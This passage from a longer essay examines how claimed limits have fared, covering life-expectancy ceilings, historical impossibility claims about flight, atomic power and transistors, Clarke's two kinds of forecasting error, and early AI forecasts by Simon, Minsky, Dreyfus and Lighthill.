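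One reader of the post cited Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* for a gloomier conclusion, that most predictions failed whoever made them and that excessive optimism was more common than excessive caution. The two views may be compatible. Several innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast, such as effective weight control, arrived only after 2000, so their list would have looked overoptimistic in that year. Scored today, it would have more forecasts that were right about feasibility but wrong about timing, though others, such as human hibernation, are still unfulfilled.

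A proper test would need a list of capabilities that people were discussing in a given year, say 1960, including some that still do not exist. Someone who did not know which capabilities had arrived would have to compile it. The test would also need the probabilities that futurists and other educated people gave at the time for each capability arriving by dates such as 1980, 2000 and 2020. If Muehlhauser's impression is correct, the futurists' probabilities should be too high for 1980 and about right for 2020, while those of other educated people should be much too low for 2020.

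Old sources allow only a partial comparison of experts and outsiders, because few past forecasting exercises included the kind of baseline poll that Muehlhauser later looked for. Researchers can collect probabilities from both groups now, but they will have to wait decades for the result.

### Who is an expert on a field's limits?

Anyone who claims a ceiling is judging both that the known methods will stop at a certain level and that nobody will find a different method that goes further.

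Specialists are the best judges of how far known methods can go. When Kurzweil argued around 2001 that computer performance would grow faster and faster, engineers already doubted it. Luu recalls that undergraduate classes taught that the recent spurt was temporary and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Clock speeds did level off within a few years, and most outsiders could not have known this would happen. Arb's researchers make a similar exception for very technical subjects such as research mathematics, where people without deep training may not even understand the question.

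Judging that no other method will work is more like forecasting borders than forecasting bombs, because there are many unrelated ways around an obstacle. After clock speeds levelled off, the computing power available for AI kept growing quickly, largely because engineers adapted video game chips, which perform many calculations at once. An expert in making single processors faster would not necessarily have predicted this. Similarly, demographers know better than anyone what people die of now, but the treatment that changes death rates may come from a chemistry laboratory.

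Expertise may even hinder forecasting. Armstrong cites an experiment in which people with great expertise in interpreting psychological drawings rejected sound evidence against their views, while people with much less expertise used it and improved. That task differs greatly from technology forecasting, but anyone who has spent a career on one approach could plausibly make the same mistake.

Time also works against the specialist. If an event has a constant chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within T years is

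P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A specialist could reasonably call a new route past some limit very unlikely if it had a 1 percent chance of appearing in any year. Compounded over fifty years, though, that chance is about 40 percent, so anyone who accepts the yearly figure should be at most about 60 percent confident that the limit will last that long. By this formula, most forecasters in the study of weapons and borders raised their probabilities too slowly as the horizon grew. The proliferation specialists came closest to it.

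For a question about limits, then, "expert" should include more than the leading authorities on the current method. People in neighboring fields may know ways around the obstacle, and practiced forecasters are used to turning such knowledge into probabilities. It also helps to ask specialists conditional questions. Poast argues that a good theory usually gives an answer that depends on conditions, not a plain yes or no. A specialist asked whether a limit will ever be overcome has to guess about every other field, but can say with some authority how far the present method will go and what somebody would have to discover to get past it.

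## Have claimed limits outside AI held?

Since the 1920s, demographers have published limits on life expectancy, and two demographers later checked those limits against the record. Almost no other field's claimed limits have been checked so systematically. Engineers and physicists have also declared many things impossible, but people mostly quote the claims that proved wrong, so these cases show how claimed limits fail but not how often.

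### Life expectancy

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which people would die if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) identified the country where women had the highest life expectancy in each year from 1840. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it by 2002, at almost 85. The record rose by nearly three months (0.243 years) per year, and a straight line accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation.

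The same chart shows the limits that experts had published. In 1928, Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American life insurance company, estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach. Together, those rates gave a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years for both sexes, when American life expectancy was about 57. Dublin assumed that there would be no "radical innovations", but one population had already exceeded his limit without any. Women in New Zealand, excluding the Māori population, had reached 65.93 years in 1921, according to figures that Dublin did not have.

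In 1990 the American demographer Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged fifty should not expect more than 35 further years unless researchers learned to control aging itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996 without any such breakthrough. Life expectancy had also passed the limits published between Dublin's and Olshansky's, and on average a limit lasted five years after publication. Some limits published after 1990 still stood in 2002. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020), which updates the chart, repeats the five-year average without mentioning the limits that still stood.

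The typical limit lasted only about five years partly because experts set their limits so low. Record life expectancy rises about 1.2 years in five years, so the typical limit must have been only about a year above the record when it was published. Dublin and his successors treated death rates not far below those already observed as the lowest possible. The count of broken limits is strong evidence against limits set this way, but much weaker evidence about a limit set decades above any observed life expectancy.

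Government forecasters were also too cautious. N-IUSSP's *Increasing but insufficient optimism about future life* shows that official forecasts of what life expectancy would be in 2000 in six European countries rose from 70–72 years in the early 1970s to about 76 in the late 1990s. Oeppen and Vaupel complained that such forecasts misled people about how much to save for retirement. They proposed extending the straight-line trend in record life expectancy, which would reach 100 years in about six decades.

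### Was the trend ever a straight line?

New Zealand held the life expectancy record for most of the years between 1876 and 1941, but demographers now distrust much of its early data. The Human Mortality Database, a standard source for this research, has withdrawn its figures for non-Māori New Zealanders before 1901 and advises extra caution for 1901 to 1921. Jasilionis, Scholz and Jdanov explain in *About Mortality Data for New Zealand* that early censuses missed people and misreported ages, and that death rates among the old were implausibly low in some years. The 1921 figure that broke Dublin's limit of 64.75 years falls within the doubtful period, but American women also passed that limit before the end of the 1930s.

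New Zealand's settlers were also probably healthier than the Europeans who stayed at home, because they had needed money for the passage and enough strength to survive the voyage. New Zealand Books' *The Healthy Country?*, a review of a history of death in New Zealand, gives this as the reason two French demographers removed the country from the record. Without New Zealand, the record rises slowly until 1885 and faster until 1960, and then its slope changes again.

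*The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies* (Vallin and Meslé, 2009) matched each segment of the rise in record life expectancy to a major advance in health. Vallin and Meslé saw room for further gains, but expected them to slow as they came from older and older people, unless a breakthrough lengthened the human life span. *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?* (Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper with tentative results, updated the segments. The record rose by 0.31 years a year from 1870 to 1960, by 0.23 from 1960 to 2009, and by 0.15 from 2009 to 2019. If the latest pace continued, the record would reach 99.4 years in 2100, about four decades later than the straight line implied. Spijker and colleagues still found no evidence that the record had reached a limit.

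### The recent slowdown

*Progress Stalled?* (Dowd, Polizzi and Tilstra, 2025) reports that death rates in several rich countries have fallen more slowly, or even risen, since the early 2010s. To support a ceiling claim, the slowdown would have to include the countries with the lowest death rates, since a country far behind them can stall because of its own drug deaths or smoking history.

In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people. Around the turn of the century, life expectancy rose by an average of about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Deaths between the ages of 55 and 74 accounted for most of the slowdown. The leading regions kept gaining at what the researchers call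 a remarkably stable pace, which they take as support for the view that life expectancy has not reached its limit.

"Stable" describes men's gains in life expectancy better than women's. In the top tenth of regions, women's annual gain fell from 66 days in the 2000s to 44 in the 2010s. In the best region it held at 48 days, or 0.13 years per year, which is just over half the pace of Oeppen and Vaupel's line. Life expectancy in the best regions is still rising, but at a rate that would have looked like a slowdown in 1990.

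| Women's record | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best country (Oeppen and Vaupel) | 1840–2000 | 0.24 years |
| Best country (Spijker and colleagues) | 1960–2009 | 0.23 years |
| Best country (Spijker and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 0.15 years |
| Best region in Western Europe (Bonnet and colleagues) | 2010–2019 | 0.13 years |

All these figures describe death rates in particular years. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead groups people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. For those born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods all gave a slower rise, of 0.22 to 0.29 years, for those born between 1939 and 2000, and none gave an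 average of 100 for any of those birth years.

Over half of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from deaths before age five, which researchers have observed rather than forecast. Early gains came largely from saving small children, and those gains shrink as fewer children die. If 26 in every thousand babies die, saving them all adds about two years to average life expectancy, assuming each then lives 80 years. If only three in a thousand die, saving them all adds about a quarter of a year.

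The forecasts for older ages are less certain. When Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some underestimated how long those people lived. The worst method was 2.4 years too low on average, or 79 percent of the gap between its forecast for the next twenty birth years and the old trend. For the best method, the figure was 13 percent. Forecast error could therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the predicted slowdown.

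In another paper on the subject, published in 2024, Olshansky argued that radical life extension is implausible this century. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from an organization that campaigns for longer lives, reports the paper's findings and the replies to it. In the countries where people live longest, about 5 percent of girls and 2 percent of boys born now would reach 100 at current death rates. Hong Kong had the highest shares, at 12.8 percent of girls and 4.4 percent of boys. Olshansky and colleagues added that these limits are "not brick walls", because researchers might find ways to slow aging.

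One critic, the aging researcher Aubrey de Grey, accepted the data but objected to the title. He argued that the paper shows lives will not lengthen much without breakthroughs, then calls those breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. The objection is fair, because population statistics show what present medicine has achieved but contain almost no information about whether someone will find a drug that slows aging.

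Olshansky's group has been more accurate about how fast life expectancy would rise than about how high it could go. He told TIME (2024) that the group had predicted in 1990 that the rise would slow early in the twenty-first century, and it did. But the limit the group set on life expectancy at age fifty was exceeded after six years.

Maximum lifespan is a separate question from life expectancy. Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* described two beliefs that had become almost mythical by the 1990s: that life expectancy could not pass about 85 years, and that nobody could live much past 120. Japanese women's life expectancy passed 85 in 2002. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has reached that age since. Wilmoth had argued that no maximum was in sight, because the age of the oldest person to die in Sweden each year had risen steadily for 130 years.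 Calment's unbroken record is mild evidence for a maximum, though an extreme case can go unmatched for decades by chance.

### Flight, atomic power and smaller chips

In October 1903, about two months before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published *The Outlook for the Flying Machine* in *The Independent*. Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover forces able to carry people between continents faster than birds, but had doubts about existing materials and engines. In *Side-Lights on Astronomy* (1906), Newcomb was firmer, writing that "no possible combination of known substances" and known machinery could carry people long distances through the air.

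A flying machine twice as long, wide and high weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb concluded from this that a machine large enough to carry a person would be at a hopeless disadvantage. But the lift on each square foot grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine needs to fly only about 41 percent faster. It also needs a light engine, and the petrol engine already existed. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower, enough to fly a machine that weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot.

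Newcomb also asked how a pilot could ever stop, since an aeroplane that loses its speed falls. Pilots solved this by slowing down just above the ground. The premises that failed, about engines and handling, were already false when Newcomb wrote them down.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a September 1933 speech that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to The Times. His reason was that physicists had to fire particles at nuclei and nearly always missed. When two of his colleagues split lithium with protons in 1932, each hit released about 17 million electronvolts for a proton that carried half a million or less, but only a handful of protons in every billion hit, so the experiment returned less than a millionth of the energy put in.

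That arithmetic was correct, and it still rules out generating power by firing protons at lithium. But it applied only if experimenters had to supply every particle. The physicist Leo Szilard read the newspaper report in London and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, in Rutherford's laboratory, and nobody knew of a suitable nucleus until the discovery of fission. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

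Engineers who knew the technology well forecast that chips would stop shrinking. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that the smallest workable transistor of the usual design would have a channel about a quarter of a micrometer long, and manufacturers reached that size in the late 1990s. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel wrote in Science that some obstacles to shrinking transistors below about 100 nanometers had "no known solutions". Manufacturers were selling chips of the 90-nanometer generation by 2004.

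One of Packan's worries was a layer of silicon dioxide that insulates part of the transistor. It was nearing a thickness of about five atoms, and a thinner layer would leak too much current. Engineers never overcame that limit, but in 2007 Intel replaced the layer with a hafnium compound that works as well when it is thicker. Later Intel turned the transistor's flat channel into an upright fin, and around 2019 manufacturers began printing patterns with light of a much shorter wavelength. The assumption that the materials and shape would stay the same turned out to be wrong.

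Forecasts that transistors would stop shrinking will still come true eventually, because silicon atoms sit about 0.2 nanometers apart and a silicon transistor can't be smaller than its atoms. Shrinking has already slowed a good deal. Names such as "2-nanometer" no longer refer to the size of any part of the transistor, and the newest transistors still have gates longer than ten nanometers.

### Clarke's two errors

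Arthur C. Clarke tried to explain such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) by describing two kinds of error. One is failure of nerve, in which the forecaster has all the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. The other is failure of imagination, in which the forecaster reasons well from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered.

Newcomb is one of Clarke's main examples of failure of nerve. Another is the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the moon. A gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, and nitroglycerine, then one of the most violent explosives, supplies about 1,500. Bickerton concluded that an explosive could not lift even itself. But a rocket leaves its fuel behind. The speed it gains is

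v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the starting mass and m₁ the mass left when the fuel has gone. To reach 11.2 kilometers a second with an exhaust speed of 3, the rocket must start with about 42 times its final mass, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up. That is hard but possible, and a Soviet probe hit the moon in 1959.

Clarke's examples of failure of imagination were Rutherford and the philosopher Auguste Comte. Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers might learn the distances, sizes and motions of the stars but never their chemical composition. He assumed that a chemist needs a sample. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in light, so astronomers can identify the elements in a star with a telescope and a prism.

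The two errors need different remedies. Any competent physicist could have found the fault in Bickerton's calculation in 1926, but no amount of checking in 1835 would have revealed Kirchhoff's discovery. Telling the two errors apart at the time is harder than Clarke made it look, because a forecaster whose calculation passes every check still cannot know whether a decisive fact is missing.

Clarke also proposed what is now called Clarke's first law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling something impossible. The first part is hard to disprove because it sets no date. Clarke based the second part on claims of impossibility that he chose because they had proved wrong, and he did not count the elderly scientists who correctly rejected perpetual motion machines. Isaac Asimov later added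 a corollary that when the public fervently embraces an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

Both of Clarke's errors lead to expecting too little. They don't cover expecting too much, as Clarke did when he predicted robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, or technologies that work but have few paying customers.

### Limits that held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for perpetual motion machines. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the mid-1800s, so the Academy relied mostly on mechanics and a long record of failed attempts. Nobody has built such a machine in the 250 years since.

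The claim that no message can travel faster than light has also held. It follows from relativity, in which such a message would arrive before it was sent for some observers. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had covered the 730 kilometers from Geneva to central Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Most physicists expected an error, and within months the team found a badly connected cable.

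Processor clock speeds stopped rising for a less fundamental reason. The heat that a square millimeter of chip gives off by switching is roughly

P = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors, C the electrical charge each one stores per volt, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor s. Then N rises by s² and f by s, while C and V each fall by s. The changes cancel, so the chip runs faster and gets no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out this rule in 1974, and it worked for about thirty years.

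Dennard scaling, in which lower voltages let smaller transistors run faster without producing more heat per unit area, failed because transistors leak current when the voltage gets too low. Once the voltage stops falling, shrinking transistors and raising their clock speed by a factor of s multiplies the heat per unit area by s², which doubles it in a typical generation where s is 1.4. In 2004 Intel cancelled a processor planned to run at 4 gigahertz. Clock speeds had risen about thirtyfold in the 1990s, but the fastest desktop processors now run at little more than 6 gigahertz. The engineers who doubted Kurzweil's forecast were right about this limit.

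Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960, apart from Concorde and its short-lived Soviet rival. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster burns much more fuel per passenger. Bo Lundberg, who directed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, argued in the early 1960s that supersonic airliners would not pay and that people on the ground would not put up with the sonic boom. Lundberg was right on both points. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines a jet that would cruise just below the speed of sound, 15 to 20 percent faster than usual. The airlines preferred cheaper flights, so Boeing dropped the idea and built the 787, which flies at ordinary speeds and uses less fuel.

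A limit of this kind can shift with prices and laws. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and in June 2025 the president ordered the regulator to lift the ban. At least one American company is trying to build a supersonic airliner. If the company finds enough passengers, Lundberg's limit will have failed after about seventy years, with no change in the physics.

### The grounds of each claim

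The table sorts these cases, and two from the 1920s and 1930s, by the ground of each claim.

| Ground | Failed | Has held |
|---|---|---|
| Proof or physical law | Bickerton on moon rockets; Haldane on commercial uses of radioactivity | Perpetual motion; messages faster than light |
| Limited resources | Birkenhead's copper shortage | Clock speeds (heat); airliner speeds (fuel) |
| Limits of a present method | Newcomb on flight; Rutherford on atomic power; Hoeneisen and Mead on transistor size | Thickness of the silicon dioxide layer |
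| Best performance so far | Dublin on life expectancy; Olshansky on life after fifty | Nobody known to have lived past 122 |

The table can't be used to estimate failure rates, because most of its cases were included for being famous. It does show how limits that failed differ from limits that held on the same grounds. In the first row, Bickerton applied the law of energy to a projectile that carries its explosive all the way, and Haldane applied thermodynamics to the radioactivity known in 1923, so each ruled out only one device. By contrast, conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of, and relativity limits the speed of every signal. Heinlein's safe forecast that there would be no time travel had similar support.

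Rutherford, Packan and Newcomb all based their claims on methods known at the time. Rutherford was right that shooting protons at nuclei wastes energy, and Packan was right about the silicon dioxide layer, but in both cases other people found another method. Newcomb's claim was worse, because the method he ruled out would have worked.

Resource limits held when getting around them cost more than it was worth. Higher copper prices made it profitable to mine poorer ores, so the shortage Birkenhead predicted never came. By contrast, too few passengers would pay the higher fares for supersonic flight. Someone who can estimate what people will pay may forecast these limits better than someone who understands the technology.

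Limits inferred from the best performance so far have the poorest record. Dublin estimated the lowest possible death rates from American tables and had no independent way to learn how much further rates could fall. New Zealand's figures, though doubtful, were evidence from outside those tables. When researchers can compare many populations, as Bonnet and colleagues did, continued improvement in the leading population is evidence against a nearby limit. They can't make that check with only one population.

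### Refuting a limit and confirming one

Passing a claimed limit refutes it immediately, but confirming one takes a proof or waiting until its date has passed. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would live to 150. Austad would win as soon as that happened, but Olshansky can't win until everyone born by 2000 has died or 2150 has passed.

Proofs have confirmed some claimed limits. In 1775, the French Academy announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or solutions to three geometry problems that mathematicians had worked on since antiquity: doubling a cube, dividing any angle into three equal parts, and squaring a circle, all with compass and straightedge. Pierre Wantzel proved the first two impossible in 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the third impossible in 1882. These proofs apply only to constructions with a compass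 and an unmarked straightedge. Archimedes had already divided angles into three equal parts using a straightedge with two marks on it.

Physical laws have no proof of that kind, only a long run of tests, and apparent refutations need checking too. OPERA's neutrino measurements seemed for several months to refute the light-speed limit. The data that appeared to break Dublin's limit on life expectancy now carry a caution in the Human Mortality Database.

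The average life of broken limits makes limits look more fragile than they are, because limits fail on known dates but never visibly succeed. Suppose every limit in a large group has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, so that it lasts twenty years on average. After ten years, about 40 percent will have failed, having lasted about five years on average. Anyone who looked only at those would underestimate the average life of a limit by a factor of four. Oeppen and Vaupel's five-year figure suffers less from this, since the older limits on their list had fallen, but any count that includes recent claims has the problem.

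Some claimed limits are too far from current capabilities to test. *We've found the true limit on how long humans can live* (Hughes, 2026) reports a study from the Skolkovo Institute in Moscow that estimated how long people would live if medicine could cure every reversible cause of aging except mutations that build up in the body's cells. A typical life would last between 146 and 194 years, and a few people might live past 550. The calculation may be right, but it can't be tested until medicine has removed the other causes, and a way to repair or replace mutated cells would raise the limit again.

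Wilmoth thought that arguing about limits far beyond experience was pointless, because anybody could assert or deny them. He proposed asking instead whether a limit is in sight, which is what a pension planner needs to know. Slowing progress is the usual sign that a limit is near, but he warned, much as Ord does, that a steady trend doesn't prove the limit is far away.

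## How did AI predictions made before 2020 fare?

In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of artificial intelligence predicted that machines would match people within ten to thirty years. Critics replied that computers would never make much progress on some of the same tasks. The predicted dates passed without such machines, but later machines did most of what the critics had ruled out.

### Dates that came too soon

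In November 1957, Herbert Simon told operations researchers in Pittsburgh what he and Allen Newell, a fellow AI pioneer, expected computers to do within ten years. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) made four predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
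| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics find beautiful | By the 1990s one program wrote pieces that some listeners took for Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about them | This has not happened |

Simon was right that computers could do both chess and theorem proving, but each took about forty years instead of the ten he predicted.

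Simon did have some evidence for his forecast. He and Newell had helped write a program that found proofs in logic, and other programs could play basic chess. But Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in 1960. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about the program and laughed at the forecast "because I knew too much about chess".

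Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, explained how such forecasts arise. Early researchers had quickly solved many problems, he wrote, but these were the easiest, and the few that remained were very hard. Machines that read print followed the same course. In 1957 one researcher expected a machine that could read a whole page at a glance in about two years, and in 1959 Bar-Hillel reported estimates of five years. Kurzweil's company introduced a reader for ordinary typefaces in 1976.

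Simon went further in 1965, writing in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI group at MIT, wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would "substantially be solved". Simon's deadline was 1985, and Minsky's fell in the 1990s. Most commercial AI in 1985 applied hand-written rules to narrow problems. In 2026 AI does much of the work of programmers and translators, but machines still cannot do jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

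These forecasts looked more sensible at the time than they do now. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organizers, including Minsky, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. They had long experience of computing, had broken the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Computers could already do calculations that people find hard, so the organizers had little reason to suspect that ordinary English would be harder.

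Still, according to the case study, there were reasons for doubt in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The IBM 701, a leading computer, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines had to assume that most of the brain's activity was wasted.

Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists also went wrong. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between simple units), said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke,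 an increase of about 5 percent a year. Hinton has since withdrawn the remark.

Hinton's forecast about AI's ability to read medical images did better than his forecast about its effect on the radiology profession. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more breast cancers and cut the work of reading scans by 44 percent. In 2026 AI reads some kinds of scan as well as specialists do, but radiologists still take responsibility for diagnoses, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

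### What the collected timelines show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950. They analyzed the 95 that included a date for machines matching human ability and reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The forecasts disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years even after excluding those beyond 2100. Yet 34 of the 95 predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts that could be checked against the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, contrary to a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

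Fifteen of the forecasts had already failed by 2012, and they showed the same preference for dates about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasts shared the old faults. That is plausible, but the number of failures is little evidence of accuracy, because until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only fail or remain unresolved. A forecast made in 2010 that it would arrive within twenty years cannot fail until 2030.

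The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable forecasts, came from a spreadsheet error. The 2014 case studies repeated the finding. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column used for the comparison apparently recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model, so Kurzweil and four other people appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

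Stuart Armstrong then compared forecasters by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports the results. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with the breadth of human ability.

| Group | Forecast AI in 10–25 years | Forecast AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
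| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but people trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest. They may have known something others did not, or they may have chosen the work because they were optimists. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts considers that kind of selection a real bias and adds that optimistic forecasts are also more likely to be published. It still judges AI forecasts to be potentially fairly informative.

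A poll from the early 1970s supports the point about publication. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked dozens of computer scientists when machines would reach adult human ability, and most expected it to take more than about forty years. The typical researcher of 1972 was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky, but few people quote the poll. It appears to count as a single prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's database.

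### Dreyfus on chess and everyday life

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND after comparing the forecasts with the programs. Chess has too many possible sequences of moves for a computer to check. A skilled human player notices that a rook looks undefended, and only then works through the possibilities. Dreyfus argued that this noticing draws on information at the edge of attention, which the player never lists. A program has to list everything or rely on rules of thumb that discard some good moves. He concluded that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", but conceded that for chess the objection was only practical.

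He thought the problem was worse outside games. A person betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarreled with the owner. Nobody can write a complete list of such facts. Language adds a circular problem, because each word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words. A program that must know what the other words mean before it can interpret any of them can never start.

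Dreyfus concluded from this that digital computers had a ceiling, and wrote that "the boundary is near". He classed understanding natural language as "totally intractable" for them and thought they could handle only a small part of chess and Go. He allowed that machines of a completely different, non-digital kind might do better in the long run. His book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) extended the argument, arguing that human skill comes from having a body and a place in the world.

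Hubert Dreyfus was mostly right about the programs of his time. Progress stalled, and researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as rules without much success. Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions remarkably prescient and credit him with being right for the right reasons, but they fault him for pushing his claims to extremes.

Chess was his weakest example. If a player has b possible moves at each turn, looking d moves ahead means examining about

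N = bᵈ

positions. In chess b is about 35, so a computer a million times faster sees only about four moves further. That supports Dreyfus. But a rule called alpha-beta pruning skips only moves that cannot change the result, and in the best case it reduces the count to about b^(d/2). The same increase in speed then buys about eight moves. Dreyfus had said that existing rules of thumb either excluded good moves or left the explosion in place. Alpha-beta excludes no good moves and leaves a much slower explosion, which faster machines could outrun. An MIT program beat Dreyfus himself in 1967, and Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, won thirty years later.

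Dreyfus's argument about language wrongly extended a conclusion about programs made of explicit facts to all programs on digital computers. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, objected to this kind of inference in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, available on the Daily Papert site. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

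A modern language model avoids the circle on a digital computer. It represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts every list in light of the others, so no word's meaning has to be final before the model can work on the rest. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's guess that such problems might need a computer whose individual components "do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That is a fair description of a neural network, but the network runs as a program on ordinary digital chips.

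### Lighthill on the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI. He spent two months on his survey, which *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) prints with replies from researchers. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy remarks that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

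Lighthill blamed the field's disappointments mainly on what he called the combinatorial explosion, the increase in possible combinations as a program's store of knowledge grows. He wrote that in theorem proving it quickly cancelled out the gains from faster computers. Programs succeeded only when people had built in detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Recognizing handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", and the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted".

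Much of Lighthill's account of AI was accurate in 1972. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and he was right to doubt them. He also saw "negligible hope" that the robot work of his day would approach human hand-eye coordination. In 2026 robots sort parcels and fold laundry, but people are still far more dexterous.

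His mistake about speech shows that the number of possibilities can explode without a program having to check them all. He thought learning from examples could work only for a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. With a thousand words, a ten-word sentence can take 10³⁰ forms. But if a program assumes that each word depends only on the one before, it needs to keep only the best sequence ending in each word at each step, which takes about ten million comparisons. Andrew Viterbi had published this method in 1967 for decoding radio signals. Speech researchers combined it with statistics learned from recordings, and by 1997 shops sold dictation software with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words.

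Lighthill also expected researchers to abandon building general-purpose robots within 25 years, according to the article *Lighthill report* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 1997, the twenty-fifth year, researchers held the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. However, his report led Britain's academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Go and language after Deep Blue

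After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn, so without pruning, a computer a million times faster can search only two or three moves further ahead. Nobody had a good formula for judging a position, either. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, 19 years after Hut's prediction.

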